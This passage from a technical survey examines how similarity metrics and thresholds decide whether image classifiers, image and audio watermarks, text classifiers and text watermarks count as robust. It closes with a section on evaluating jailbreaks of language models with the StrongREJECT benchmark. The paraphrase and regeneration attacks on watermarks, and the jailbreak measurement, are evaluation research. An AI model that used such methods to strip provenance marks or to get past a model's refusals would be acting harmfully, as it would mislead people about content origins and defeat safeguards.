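Comparing robustness across metrics requires thresholds at which people notice the changes equally often. The evaluator picks a target rate, runs each attack at several strengths, and asks people under one viewing procedure which changes they notice. Each metric's threshold is the strength at which viewers notice changes at the target rate. For a target of 25%, interpolating linearly between the rates that Laidlaw and colleagues measured at their medium and large limits gives thresholds of about 6/255 for L-infinity and 1,600 for L2. The evaluator should then check these thresholds with new viewers.

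The "medium" limits behind the 32.5% figure are only loosely matched for noticeability, because people noticed recolouring far more often than the other four attack types. Using the "small" limit for recolouring would have made the five much closer in how often people noticed them. Each rate in the viewer study is based on roughly 670 answers, so a rate near 12% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points even if all the answers were independent.

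The match also holds only for the images people saw. Laidlaw and colleagues generated them by attacking classifiers hardened against each attack, and the same limits might produce more or less visible changes on another classifier. An evaluator comparing two very different defences should therefore show viewers images made by attacking each one.

We can infer without consulting viewers that robustness to a set of changes carries over to any smaller set inside it. The wider limits in *S2O* contain the narrower ones, so a classifier that truly withstands every change within the wider limits on 30% of images must withstand every change within the narrower ones on at least 30%. Robustness within the narrower limits doesn't guarantee the same robustness within the wider ones. On CIFAR-10, neither L-infinity at 8/255 nor L2 at 1.0 contains the other, so a score under one doesn't guarantee any level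 of robustness under the other.

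## How does the metric change the verdict on an image or audio watermark?

In a watermark test, software alters a picture to add the mark, and an attacker then alters it again to remove the mark. Evaluators measure similarity after each change, and either measurement can change the verdict.

### How a detector finds the mark

Most invisible watermarks for finished pictures carry a string of bits, which the encoder network spreads over the picture and the decoder network reads back. An unmarked picture yields a string too, but its bits should match the true ones only about half the time, like coin tosses. The detector therefore counts the matching bits and reports a mark if there are more than a threshold $\tau$. For a message of $k$ bits, the chance of a false alarm is

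$$\mathrm{FPR}(\tau)=\sum_{i=\tau+1}^{k}\binom{k}{i}\,2^{-k}$$

*Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a 100-bit watermark with a detection threshold of 70 matching bits, which makes the false positive rate 0.0016%. If the decoder still reads 80% of the bits correctly from a damaged picture, the detector finds 99% of the marks. A second decoder reads 90% of the bits correctly, but it also matches 70% of them, rather than half, on unmarked pictures. Its threshold has to rise to 87 to keep false positives as rare, and it then finds only 80% of the marks. Several earlier papers reported only the share of correct bits, which would rank the second decoder higher.

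The length of the message also matters. At the false positive rate of 0.01% that *WARP* allows, a 30-bit mark needs 26 correct bits, so it tolerates errors in 13% of its bits. A 256-bit mark needs about 159 and tolerates errors in 38%. Averaged over all attacks, *WARP* detected the 30-bit watermark HiDDeN in 82% of pictures at a false positive rate of 10%, but in only 1% at a rate of one in 100 million, which requires all 30 bits to match.

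Other watermarks are built into the image generator. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a picture. The watermark Tree-Ring hides a pattern in the starting noise, and its detector runs the process backwards to estimate that noise and look for the pattern. Stable Signature instead alters the last stage of the generator, which produces the pixels, so that every picture carries the watermark.

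### Marked against clean

The first comparison tests whether the mark is invisible. Lu and colleagues built a benchmark called W-Bench and a watermark called VINE, and measured how much each of 13 watermarks changed 10,000 photographs. The table shows four of the watermarks, with the share of marks detected after regeneration at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Watermark | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | Detected after regeneration |
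|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIN | 43.19 dB | 0.985 | 0.0270 | 1.13 | 45% |
| TrustMark | 41.27 dB | 0.991 | 0.0026 | 0.86 | 9% |
| VINE-Base | 40.51 dB | 0.995 | 0.0029 | 0.08 | 91% |
| StegaStamp | 29.65 dB | 0.911 | 0.0645 | 7.61 | 91% |

Of the 13 watermarks, CIN is the least visible by PSNR, TrustMark by LPIPS, and VINE-Base by SSIM and FID. By all four metrics, StegaStamp changes the picture much more than these three do, and Lu and colleagues report dark artefacts in its pictures. An evaluator who looked only at detection after regeneration would call StegaStamp and VINE-Base equally good.

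Watermarks built into a generator have no unmarked original to compare with, so *WARP* generated pictures with and without each of six marks and compared both sets with real photographs. For five of the six, the marked set had a slightly lower FID, so by this measure those marks do no harm. But marks of this kind can still spoil an existing photograph. When Lu and colleagues converted real photographs into noise, added Tree-Ring and two similar marks, and turned the noise back into pictures, the results differed markedly from the originals.

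### WAVES: detection against quality

*WAVES* established the usual method for the second comparison, between the attacked image and the watermarked one, in 2024. It ran 26 attacks, most of them at several strengths, on Stable Signature, Tree-Ring and StegaStamp, using three collections of 5,000 images. The benchmark plots the detection rate against the loss of quality instead of fixing one similarity threshold, so a reader can look up the rate at any threshold. Scionis and colleagues plot robust accuracy for classifiers in much the same way.

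The quality axis combines eight metrics in four groups:

- PSNR, SSIM and normalised mutual information, which measures how well the pixel values of one image predict those of the other
- FID and a version of it that uses CLIP
- LPIPS
- two automatic ratings, one for aesthetics and one for artefacts

These metrics have different units, so *WAVES* puts them on a common scale. For each metric, it pools the attacked images from all attacks, watermarks and collections and orders them from least to most damaged. The value at the 10% point, $Q_{10}$, becomes 0.1, and the value at the 90% point, $Q_{90}$, becomes 0.9. If a higher $q$ means more damage, a linear scale through those points is

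$$\tilde q=0.1+0.8\,\frac{q-Q_{10}}{Q_{90}-Q_{10}}$$

The benchmark then averages the metrics within each group and averages the four results. LPIPS makes up a quarter of the final score and PSNR a twelfth. These weights come from the grouping, not from any measurement of what people notice.

### How one attack changes the scores of the others

The scale depends on which attacks are in the pool. Suppose an evaluator has one metric and four attacks, and each attack damages its 100 images equally (these figures are invented). The evaluator then adds a fifth attack that nearly destroys the picture.

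| Attack | Raw damage | Score with four attacks | Score with five attacks | Marks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 90% |
| B | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 80% |
| C | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 70% |
| D | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 20% |
| E | 0.90 | not in the pool | 0.90 | 0% |

Adding attack E to the pool lowers D's score from 0.90 to 0.40, although D's images haven't changed. This can change the verdict on a watermark because *WAVES* compares watermarks by their average detection rate over attack strengths that score below 0.8. With four attacks in the pool, D is too damaging to count, and the average over A, B and C is 80%. With five, D counts and E doesn't, so the average over A, B, C and D falls to 65%.

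When scores are averaged over more than one metric, adding a new attack can also change the order of the existing ones. Suppose attack X scores 0.8 on PSNR and 0.2 on LPIPS, and attack Y scores 0.3 and 0.6. X looks more damaging, with an average of 0.50 against 0.45. If a new attack doubles the range of the PSNR scale but not the LPIPS scale, the PSNR scores shrink to 0.45 for X and 0.20 for Y. X now averages 0.33 and Y averages 0.40, so Y looks more damaging.

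In *WAVES* itself, blur averages about 1.2, well past the 90% point, even though the benchmark limits the strength of its distortions to keep quality reasonable. *WAVES* criticises earlier papers for using extreme settings, such as a crop that removes 90% of the picture, to show off a watermark's robustness. But its limits predate the scale, so the scale partly reflects the designers' judgement of what is reasonable.

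The stated reason for merging the metrics is that all eight rank the attacks in nearly the same order. The ranking given as evidence covers only one watermark, Tree-Ring, on one of the three collections. Later benchmarks found larger disagreements between metrics.

The way a benchmark combines detection and quality also affects which attack looks strongest. *WAVES* first ranks attacks by how much each reduces image quality by the time detection has dropped to 95%. Against StegaStamp, regeneration with a diffusion model ties for first, with a quality loss of 0.33, and rotation is fifth, with 0.42. Yet across all strengths, the detector still found 94% of the marks after regeneration and only 36% after rotation. Much of rotation's measured quality loss probably comes from metrics that penalise any movement of the picture. For an evaluator who accepts a tilted photograph as the same photograph,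 StegaStamp is much less robust than its reputation suggests.

### W-Bench and edited pictures

W-Bench also plots robustness against image quality, but no axis shows how much the attack changed the image. Its quality axis averages normalised PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and FID between the watermarked image and the clean one, so it measures only the change made by the watermark.

The robustness axis averages detection over four kinds of editing: regeneration, edits to the whole picture, edits to part of it, and turning it into a video. Within each kind, Lu and colleagues average over levels of difficulty, such as noise settings from 60 to 240 for regeneration. They note that the high settings can alter a picture significantly and add invented detail. The average therefore mixes pictures that still look like the original with some that may not, and including a larger number of mild settings would raise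 it.

Many of the edits change the content on purpose. One prompt turns a pizza into a burger, and another covers a grassy field in snow. The watermark MBRS survived in 99.5% of pictures after regeneration, but in only 7.5% after the whole picture was edited with the program UltraEdit. Whether MBRS is robust depends on whether its mark ought to survive such an edit. Lu and colleagues want to protect photographers whose pictures other people rework without credit, so for their purpose the mark should survive.

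In *Understanding Semantic Perturbations on In-Processing Generative Image Watermarks*, Nakra and Wu (2026) tested edits that changed a generated picture's meaning by increasing amounts. They replaced the most prominent object with the same object in a new texture, another object of the same kind, or something else entirely, such as a fire hydrant in place of a dog. Watermarks that had survived many ordinary distortions often became almost undetectable, while image quality stayed high. A no-reference metric would permit all of these edits. A rule that the picture must still show a dog would exclude the fire hydrant edit. But if the watermark is meant to label machine-made pictures, neither criterion fits, because a generated picture of a fire hydrant is still machine-made.

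### Three excluded transformations

Evaluators can also use a quality score to decide which attacks count. In *Where is the Watermark?*, Bulychev, Marchant and Rubinstein (2025) present MELB, a watermark that shows which parts of a picture somebody has altered. They tested eight transformations and scored each for quality on a combination of SSIM, LPIPS and PSNR. They declared the three that scored below half out of scope, because an attacker wants the picture to keep its quality, but still print those results in grey. The table shows their figures for MS-COCO photographs, with averages calculated from them. The figures for StegaStamp come from an earlier paper.

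| Transformation | In scope | MELB | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn | yes | 97.3% | 0.0% |
| JPEG compression | yes | 96.9% | 100.0% |
| Blur | yes | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| Noise | yes | 87.7% | 99.8% |
| Contrast change | yes | 16.0% | 99.8% |
| Half brightness | no | 60.6% | 99.8% |
| Compression network Bmshj18 | no | 4.1% | 99.8% |
| Compression network Cheng20 | no | 2.0% | 100.0% |
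| Average of the five in scope | | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| Average of all eight | | 58.0% | 87.4% |

The exclusion shrinks StegaStamp's lead from 29 points to half a point. The comparison still favors MELB, because MELB's threshold wrongly flags about 6% of unmarked photographs in this collection, while StegaStamp's is meant to flag fewer than 1%. Ranking the two by their worst case instead of their average puts MELB ahead, because rotating an image by 90 degrees defeats StegaStamp completely.

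PSNR has no maximum, so when it is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the halfway cut-off depends on the end points chosen. The 90-degree rotation stayed in scope, though all three metrics would normally score it very badly unless the image was first rotated back. Bulychev and colleagues also found that the three metrics did not rank the transformations consistently, contrary to the pattern in *WAVES*.

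The two papers disagree about how much the compression network Bmshj18 degrades images. *WAVES* ran it at quality levels 1 to 7 and reported an average quality loss of about 0.34, roughly half that of rotation. Bulychev and colleagues ran it at level 3 and found it among the most damaging transformations. Part of the difference may come from the images, but the two scores also use different metrics and pools. An evaluator who followed *WAVES* would have kept the network in the test, and MELB would have failed.

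### Regeneration and rotation in WARP

The largest of these benchmarks is *WARP*, which tested 32 watermarks against 34 attacks and processed more than 2.8 million images. Of these watermarks, 26 are added to finished images and six are built into an image generator. The attacks include ordinary distortions, regeneration, image-cleanup software, and methods that researchers designed or tested for removing watermarks. No watermark survived every attack. Most modern watermarks survived moderate compression, blur and small crops. Regeneration destroyed most of the watermarks added to finished images, but some built-in ones, such as Gaussian Shading, survived it much better.

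*WARP* scored the attacked pictures with LPIPS, CLIP-IQA and an automatic rating of aesthetics. The scores differ most for the strongest regeneration attacks, which redraw the picture with the image generator FLUX. The redrawn pictures score at or near the top on CLIP-IQA and aesthetics, sometimes above the watermarked picture. But their LPIPS distance from the original is large, because the generator has replaced much of the detail. Rotated pictures also have a large LPIPS distance, because their content has moved, but their CLIP-IQA and aesthetic scores hardly change.

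| Attack | LPIPS | CLIP-IQA and aesthetics | Would a viewer recognise the same photograph? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regeneration with FLUX | far from the original | near the top | depends on how much detail changed |
| Rotation | far from the original | almost unchanged | yes |

Most watermarks would look robust under a strict LPIPS limit, which would exclude both attacks, but would fail under a CLIP-IQA limit, which would permit both. Neither limit can allow the rotation while excluding the regenerated picture, and the same was true of the PSNR floors in the invented dog example. The last column is a judgement rather than a measurement, because *WARP* relies on automatic scores and reports no human ratings.

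The threshold an evaluator sets can matter as much as the choice of metric. *WARP* recorded LPIPS as it gradually increased the strength of one removal method. Nearly every watermark it tested went from readable to unreadable between an LPIPS of 0.12 and 0.20. With a threshold of 0.10, an evaluator would report that almost all of them withstand this attack, and with a threshold of 0.25, that almost none do. The exception was an older watermark, DCT CAISS, whose decoder still read about 65% of the bits correctly at an LPIPS of 0.35.

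A quality limit doesn't help against some attacks. *WARP* also tested adding a second watermark on top of the first. With most watermarks, applying the same one again with a new message effectively erased the old message. Watermarks that depend on a secret key could survive if the second user had a different key. The second mark changes the picture about as much as the first did, so a limit loose enough to permit the watermark will usually permit this attack too. Excluding the attack requires limiting access to the encoder.

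### Image size

Detection rates also rise with image size. *WARP* tested 24 of the watermarks against 39 versions of its attacks on five image collections. The mean detection rate was 59.0% on the smallest images (299 by 299 pixels) and 72.5% on the largest (2040 by 1300).

Image size affects how well a watermark survives because each decoder shrinks the picture to a fixed size, typically between 224 and 512 pixels, before reading the mark. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels much of the fine-grained damage from an attack on the full-size image. After JPEG compression at quality 50, the share of wrong bits was 20% on the smallest images and 7% on the largest. Shrinking helps less against regeneration, which replaces the content instead of disturbing individual pixels. There, the share of wrong bits fell only from 37% to 31%.

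The gain comes partly from how the benchmark defines an attack. It keeps the attack's settings constant but lets similarity vary, and a five-pixel blur alters a large image less than a small one. Lu and colleagues saw the same effect when they enlarged their test images. If an evaluator strengthened the attacks on large images until their LPIPS matched that of small images, some of the 13.5-point gain might disappear.

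The five collections differ in content as well as picture size. *WARP* argues that size is the main cause, because generated pictures and photographs of similar size gave almost the same results. The watermarks ranked in much the same order on each collection as on MS-COCO, with rank correlations above 0.88. The share of wrong bits was less stable, varying across the collections by 2 points for StegaStamp and by 19 for DWT SVM, a 512-bit watermark. The test left out the built-in watermarks, whose generators fix the picture size.

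### What developers test

Developers choose which changes to base a watermark's robustness claims on, and they can choose ones it handles well. The extreme crop that *WAVES* criticises comes from the paper that introduced Stable Signature. In the *WAVES* tests, Stable Signature survived cropping in 99.5% of cases, but blur removed it every time and regeneration with a diffusion model almost every time. A 90% crop is a huge change by any full-reference metric, but surviving it gave no evidence that the watermark would survive much smaller changes of another kind.

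For SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, Gowal and colleagues had people judge whether each alteration on their list preserves the content. None of the benchmarks above does this. People can judge that a rotated picture preserves the content even though its PSNR is low, and their judgment of one alteration doesn't depend on which others are on the list. But Gowal and colleagues report averages over everyday alterations and treat deliberate attacks separately, so a high average is weak evidence that the watermark would survive an attacker who searches for the most effective alteration.

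### Audio watermarks

Sound has a close relative of PSNR, the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). If $x_t$ is the original waveform at time $t$ and $x'_t$ the altered one, then

$$\mathrm{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_t x_t^2}{\sum_t (x_t-x'_t)^2}$$

A higher value means a smaller change relative to the energy of the recording. Like PSNR, it can rank changes in badly the wrong order. The table applies the formula to a one-minute recording of a single speaker, assuming the silenced word has average loudness.

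| Change | SNR | What a listener notices |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the waveform upside down | −6.0 dB | nothing |
| Halve the amplitude | 6.0 dB | the recording is quieter |
| Silence the word "not" for a quarter of a second | 23.8 dB | the sentence means the opposite |

An SNR floor of 20 dB would permit only the change that reverses the meaning.

PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) avoids the first two errors. It aligns the recordings in time, adjusts their volume, estimates how loud each frequency band sounds, and turns the differences into a score. ViSQOL (virtual speech quality objective listener) compares the recordings' spectrograms, which show the energy at each frequency over time, using a measure adapted from SSIM. It converts the result into a predicted listener rating. Listeners normally rate recordings from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), and the average over many listeners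 is the mean opinion score. Some neural networks predict that score from one recording alone, much as CLIP-IQA rates a single picture.

None of these metrics checks what the speaker says. In the recording without "not", PESQ and ViSQOL register a short gap, and a network that scores only the altered version may detect no flaw. The metrics also disagree when a generative model speaks the same words again in a similar voice, as they do for regenerated pictures. SNR is very low because the new waveform doesn't line up with the old one. PESQ and ViSQOL penalise differences in timing and tone, but the new recording can get an excellent rating when it is scored by itself.

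*SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025) tested nine audio watermarks on speech and music with 22 types of attack in 109 settings. It names PESQ and ViSQOL as examples of quality metrics. To measure how much a watermark changes a recording, its formula subtracts the quality score of the marked version from that of the original. Read literally, the formula would give zero for two equally clear recordings of different sentences. PESQ and ViSQOL avoid this because each compares the two recordings directly. For attacks, the formula compares the attacked recording with the clean original, not with the marked version the attacker started from.

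The attacks fall into three groups: direct changes to the signal such as noise and compression, playing the audio aloud and re-recording it, and processing by generative models. For the last group, Wen and colleagues trained 35 models that convert voices or turn text into speech. The developers of all nine watermarks had claimed robustness, but mostly against the first group. Only one set of developers had tested against generative models, on a few types of change, and none had shown that their watermark survives re-recording. Re-recording adds delay and echo, which sharply lower the SNR even though listeners still recognise the song. Wen and colleagues found that none of the watermarks withstood every attack, and that eight of the attacks were highly effective against all nine.

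## What counts as the same text?

An image's pixel values can change by a step or two without anyone noticing, but a reader who compares two texts letter by letter will find every difference. The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether a text's meaning has changed, because one inserted word can reverse a sentence and a rewrite can keep the meaning while replacing nearly every word.

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) therefore replaces "indistinguishable" with four possible limits. An altered text may have to keep its meaning, stay grammatical, differ from the original in only a few characters, or look unaltered. As with images, the limits that apply depend on the attacker's purpose. Someone trying to get a plagiarised essay past a checker needs correct grammar, but someone sharing an illegal PDF can leave the alterations visible,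 because the people who download it don't mind them.

### Four ways to compare two sentences

The invented sentence "The bridge is safe for lorries" can be altered by inserting one word, as in "The bridge is not safe for lorries", or by paraphrasing it faithfully, as in "Trucks can cross this bridge without danger".

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other, counted in characters or words. Dividing the word-level distance by the number of words in the original gives the word error rate. Edit distance is exact and quick to compute, and some proofs about watermarks use it, but it does not measure meaning.

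Embedding similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of the two texts, as it is for images.

BERTScore, from Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, compares texts word by word (strictly, by tokens, which are words or pieces of words). A network gives each word $x_i$ of the original and each word $x'_j$ of the altered text an embedding that depends on its context. Each word is then paired with its closest match in the other text:

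$$R=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i\max_j\cos(x_i,x'_j)\qquad P=\frac{1}{|x'|}\sum_j\max_i\cos(x_i,x'_j)\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

$R$ measures how well the altered text covers the original, $P$ how well the original covers the altered text, and $F$ combines them.

The fourth method is to have a language model read both texts and answer a question about them. The wording of the question matters. Morris and colleagues ask whether the change preserves the meaning, because people who rate how "similar" two sentences are may give a high score to sentences that differ in one crucial word.

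| Measure | Inserted "not" | Faithful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance in words | 1 | 7 |
| Word error rate | 17% | 117% |
| Shared words, as a share of all different words used | 86% | 8% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| BERTScore | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| Same claim? (correct answer) | no | yes |

The scores in the first three rows are exact. The BERTScore row uses assumed match scores of 0.97 for the six repeated words, 0.60 for "not", and 0.70 on average for the words of the paraphrase. The embedding scores are averages over nine models that *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested on a similar trio of sentences, the first of which was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Eight of the nine models scored the negated sentence as closer to the original than the paraphrase, which people had rated 0.96 out of 1 for similarity, and the ninth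 scored the two equally.

Every numerical measure in the table rates the reversal as a smaller change than the paraphrase, so any threshold that admits the paraphrase also admits the reversal. Embeddings have this flaw because they represent a word's meaning based on the words around it, as *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains, and a sentence and its negation share nearly all their words. BERTScore has the same weakness. In *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021), translations in which one wrong word reversed the sentiment still had an average BERTScore of 0.85.

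But Cao's trio is worse than typical. Across all the sentence pairs that people had rated at least 0.8 for similarity, the models put the paraphrase closer to the original than the negation 77% of the time. The result probably depends a lot on how many words the paraphrase reuses. In the test sentences Frias (2026) wrote for *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original and full rewrites about 6%. When reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine embedding set-ups usually distinguished them. The embeddings do contain some information about negation, but ordinary differences in wording outweigh it.

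Frias also tested a filter already in use, which was meant to stop software from changing the meaning of an instruction while rewriting it. The filter raised an alarm if the similarity fell below 0.60. It caught none of 56 changes of meaning, all of which scored 0.83 or higher. One of them turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. A stricter threshold would hardly have helped, because even the best one, chosen using the correct answers, did only slightly better than chance. The test sets were small, and all came from one project.

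### Attacks on text classifiers, re-tested

Morris and colleagues examined two well-known attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. Both were reported to have high success rates and to preserve meaning. But in one film review, one of the attacks replaced "riveting" with "baffling", so the classifier was arguably right to switch from positive to negative.

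People rated whether the changes preserved the text's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the threshold of 4 that Morris and colleagues had set. A grammar checker found new errors in 38% of the altered texts overall, 50% for TextFooler and 32% for GeneticAttack. People shown a mix of real and altered review sentences classified them correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

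The researchers looked for thresholds at which people agreed that the meaning survived. TextFooler had allowed a word swap if the embeddings of the two words had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. The researchers raised that minimum to 0.9, required at least 0.98 between the embeddings of the whole text before and after the changes, and rejected texts in which the grammar checker found new errors. They then ran the same search under these rules against BERT, a widely used language network, trained for five tasks. Two of the tasks ask whether one sentence follows from another, and people didn't rate the texts for those.

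| Task | Meaning rating, before and after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41, 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp business reviews | 3.05, 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences from film reviews | 3.37, 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Success fell by 71 to 88 percentage points although the classifiers were the same. Removing the grammar check raised success by less than two points on any task, whereas removing the word threshold brought it back to between 53% and 87%.

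The stricter rules also reversed a comparison between the attacks. TextFooler had the higher reported success rate because it defined synonyms more loosely. Under the same rules, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's, but it used more than 40 times as many queries.

Morris and colleagues' result applies to word swaps within a narrow range and doesn't show that BERT is robust to rewording. A minimum similarity of 0.98 excludes most real paraphrases along with the bad synonyms, and they didn't establish how BERT would handle paraphrases that preserve meaning.

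Later studies support the complaint about synonyms. Crowdworkers in *BERT is Robust!* (2021) tended to disagree that the substituted words preserved the meaning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) found that four common ways of choosing substitutes produce a large share of invalid ones, partly because a thesaurus lists synonyms for every sense of a word. It also found that the usual embedding-similarity filters miss many of them. This is a problem for both the original attacks and Morris and colleagues' repair, which sets thresholds on the same kind of score. Those thresholds work on average for the swaps that people rated, but a different attack would need new ratings.

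Even a perfect test of whether two texts mean the same thing wouldn't settle whether a classifier should give them the same answer. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the right answer if the task is to tell modern English from Shakespeare's.

### Paraphrases of watermarked text

Many text watermarks make a language model slightly prefer words selected by a secret key. The detector counts how many of the preferred words a text contains. A paraphrase replaces some of them with non-preferred words, so the signal weakens as an evaluator permits more rewording.

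*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) treated a paraphrase as keeping roughly the same meaning if it scored above 0.76 on P-SP. This metric averages the embeddings of all the word pieces in each text and takes the cosine between the two averages. The threshold was the average score for paraphrases written by people, while unrelated paragraphs from the same book averaged 0.09. The table shows the paper's results for text from GPT2-XL at a false positive rate of 1%, including those for DetectGPT, a detector that doesn't need a watermark.

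| Rewording | Paraphrases above 0.76 | Watermark detected | DetectGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 100.0% | 70.3% |
| About 20% of words | 99.2% | 97.1% | 28.7% |
| About 40% | 98.4% | 85.8% | 15.4% |
| About 60% | 96.9% | 68.9% | 8.7% |
| About 60%, and reordered | 94.3% | 57.2% | 4.6% |

The rule accepts nearly everything in the table, so we can't use it to choose between a detection rate of 97% and one of 57%. It would also accept some texts that it shouldn't. An average doesn't depend on word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get a perfect score. Adding a single "not" to a text of 300 words also barely changes the average.

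*Watermark under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes WaterPark, a benchmark that covered 12 watermarks and 12 attacks by May 2025. It reports detection rates alongside word error rate, BERTScore, P-SP and BLEU, which counts matching word sequences. It sets no cut-off for sameness, so the reader has to decide which attacks changed the text too much. The detection rates for five of the watermarks, again at a false positive rate of 1%, show how much this decision matters.

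| Watermark | 20% reworded | 40% reworded | 60% reworded | 60% reworded, 20% reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDF | 98.8% | 96.2% | 84.0% | 68.6% |
| GO | 97.1% | 84.7% | 50.0% | 37.8% |
| TGRL | 95.2% | 85.8% | 55.0% | 40.6% |
| UG | 94.0% | 91.6% | 84.8% | 84.6% |
| SIR | 90.2% | 81.4% | 5.0% | 6.7% |

UG ranks fourth of these five under the mildest rewording and first under the strongest. Liang and colleagues explain that UG's favored words stay the same throughout a text, whereas TGRL and GO choose theirs anew at each position based on the words just before, so changing one word also disrupts the next few positions. An evaluator's conclusion about SIR depends on where testing stops, because it looks respectable at 40% but useless at 60%.

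Other evaluators limit the attacker instead of the text. A single rewrite by ChatGPT brought every watermark in WaterPark below 30%, but Liang and colleagues note that a model that capable may fall outside their threat model, because an attacker who has one could use it to produce unmarked text. *Look It Up* (2026) justifies capping the attack at 10% of a text's tokens with much the same argument, that a strong rewrite of the whole text comes close to writing a new one.

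That argument holds only if rewriting takes as much skill as writing, and there is evidence that it doesn't. In *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, from August 2026, the attacker's model has 3 billion parameters and the model that wrote the text has 8 billion. The attacker's model still removed four existing watermarks from between 33% and 48% of documents, at a false positive rate of 5%, while keeping at least 90% of the content by the study's own measure. A 10% budget doesn't protect meaning either, because it allows 30 changes in a 300-word article, and each could reverse the meaning of a sentence.

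*SemField* (2026) tests sentence-by-sentence rewriting separately from whole-document rewriting, and calls the latter the true test for a watermark tied to meaning. The text-quality check it describes uses watermarked text that hasn't been rewritten, so it can't show whether the rewrites kept the meaning.

### Quality and content as separate scores

*Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (August 2026) uses two separate scores. $F$ rates how well the watermarked text is written, without a reference text, and $Q$ rates how much of the watermarked text's content survives an attack. A fluent article on another subject could get a high $F$ but would get a very low $Q$. The language model Qwen3-32B assigns both scores, which are averaged over three runs.

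For $Q$, the judge gives four ratings from 0 to 5. Recall measures whether the attacked text still takes up each point of the original, and detail precision whether its figures, names and dates are right. The other two ratings measure how much the text adds and how far it contradicts the original, so they count against it:

$$Q=5\%\times\big(r_{\text{recall}}+r_{\text{detail}}+(5-r_{\text{added}})+(5-r_{\text{contradiction}})\big)$$

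A wrong date lowers detail precision without counting as a contradiction. A reversed claim counts as a contradiction even if every detail is intact, which is the case that edit distance and embeddings get wrong. Here are four invented examples, with ratings chosen to fit the study's scale:

| Attacked text | Recall | Detail | Added | Contradiction | $Q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful paraphrase | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
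| One claim reversed | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 95% |
| Many points left out | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Whole message reversed | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 75% |

The study's main threshold is 90%, so a text can lose two of its twenty points and still pass. A text that reverses the whole message fails, but one that reverses a single claim can pass. If that claim is the dosage advice in a medical article, the score is misleading. The study presents its equal weights as a measurement choice, not as a judgment that an omission is as serious as a contradiction. An evaluator could set a separate limit on contradictions.

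In the most severe test of the study's own watermark, the attacker had the detector and its secret key. With the largest search, 85.4% of the texts evaded detection, but only 39.7% also kept 90% of their content, as the success rate requires. The watermark therefore withstood the attack on about 15% of texts if any evasion counts as a success, and on about 60% if the content must also survive.

These attacks didn't use the judge's scores to choose among rewrites. An attacker who did might find more texts that pass both tests, and might also find texts that the judge rates too highly. The study covers only English news passages of up to 256 tokens, and no human checked the judge's ratings. $Q$ also compares each rewrite with the watermarked text, so a rewrite that corrects a factual error loses points.

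### Requests to a language model

A person who rewords a request to get past a language model's safeguards wants an answer that supplies what the original request sought, whether or not the new wording means the same as the old. Rando and colleagues object to norm bounds on requests for a similar reason. Evaluators therefore have to judge the answer, but until 2024 many checked only whether the model had refused.

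Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argue that this check greatly exaggerates success. ("Jailbreak" is the usual name for a way of getting past a model's refusals.) Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 prohibited requests and scores each answer for usefulness:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Refusal is 0 or 1. A language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is from 1 to 5, and the formula rescales both ratings to a range of 0 to 1. An answer that doesn't refuse but gets 2 for specificity and 3 for being convincing scores (0.25 + 0.5)/2, or about 0.38. A check only for refusals would count it as a complete success.

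To test the score, Souly and colleagues compared the median ratings five people gave 1,361 answers with the ratings from several automatic scorers. The last column shows how well each scorer's ranking of 17 jailbreaks for GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking.

| Scorer | Average error (scale 0 to 1) | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 Judge | +0.21 | 0.16 |
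| OpenAI's moderation service | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Searching for refusal phrases overstated success by almost half the scale and ranked the jailbreaks in an order closer to the reverse of the correct one. StrongREJECT does better mostly because it recognises worthless answers. On answers that people found at least partly harmful, its typical error was 0.20, hardly better than GPT-4 Judge's 0.21.

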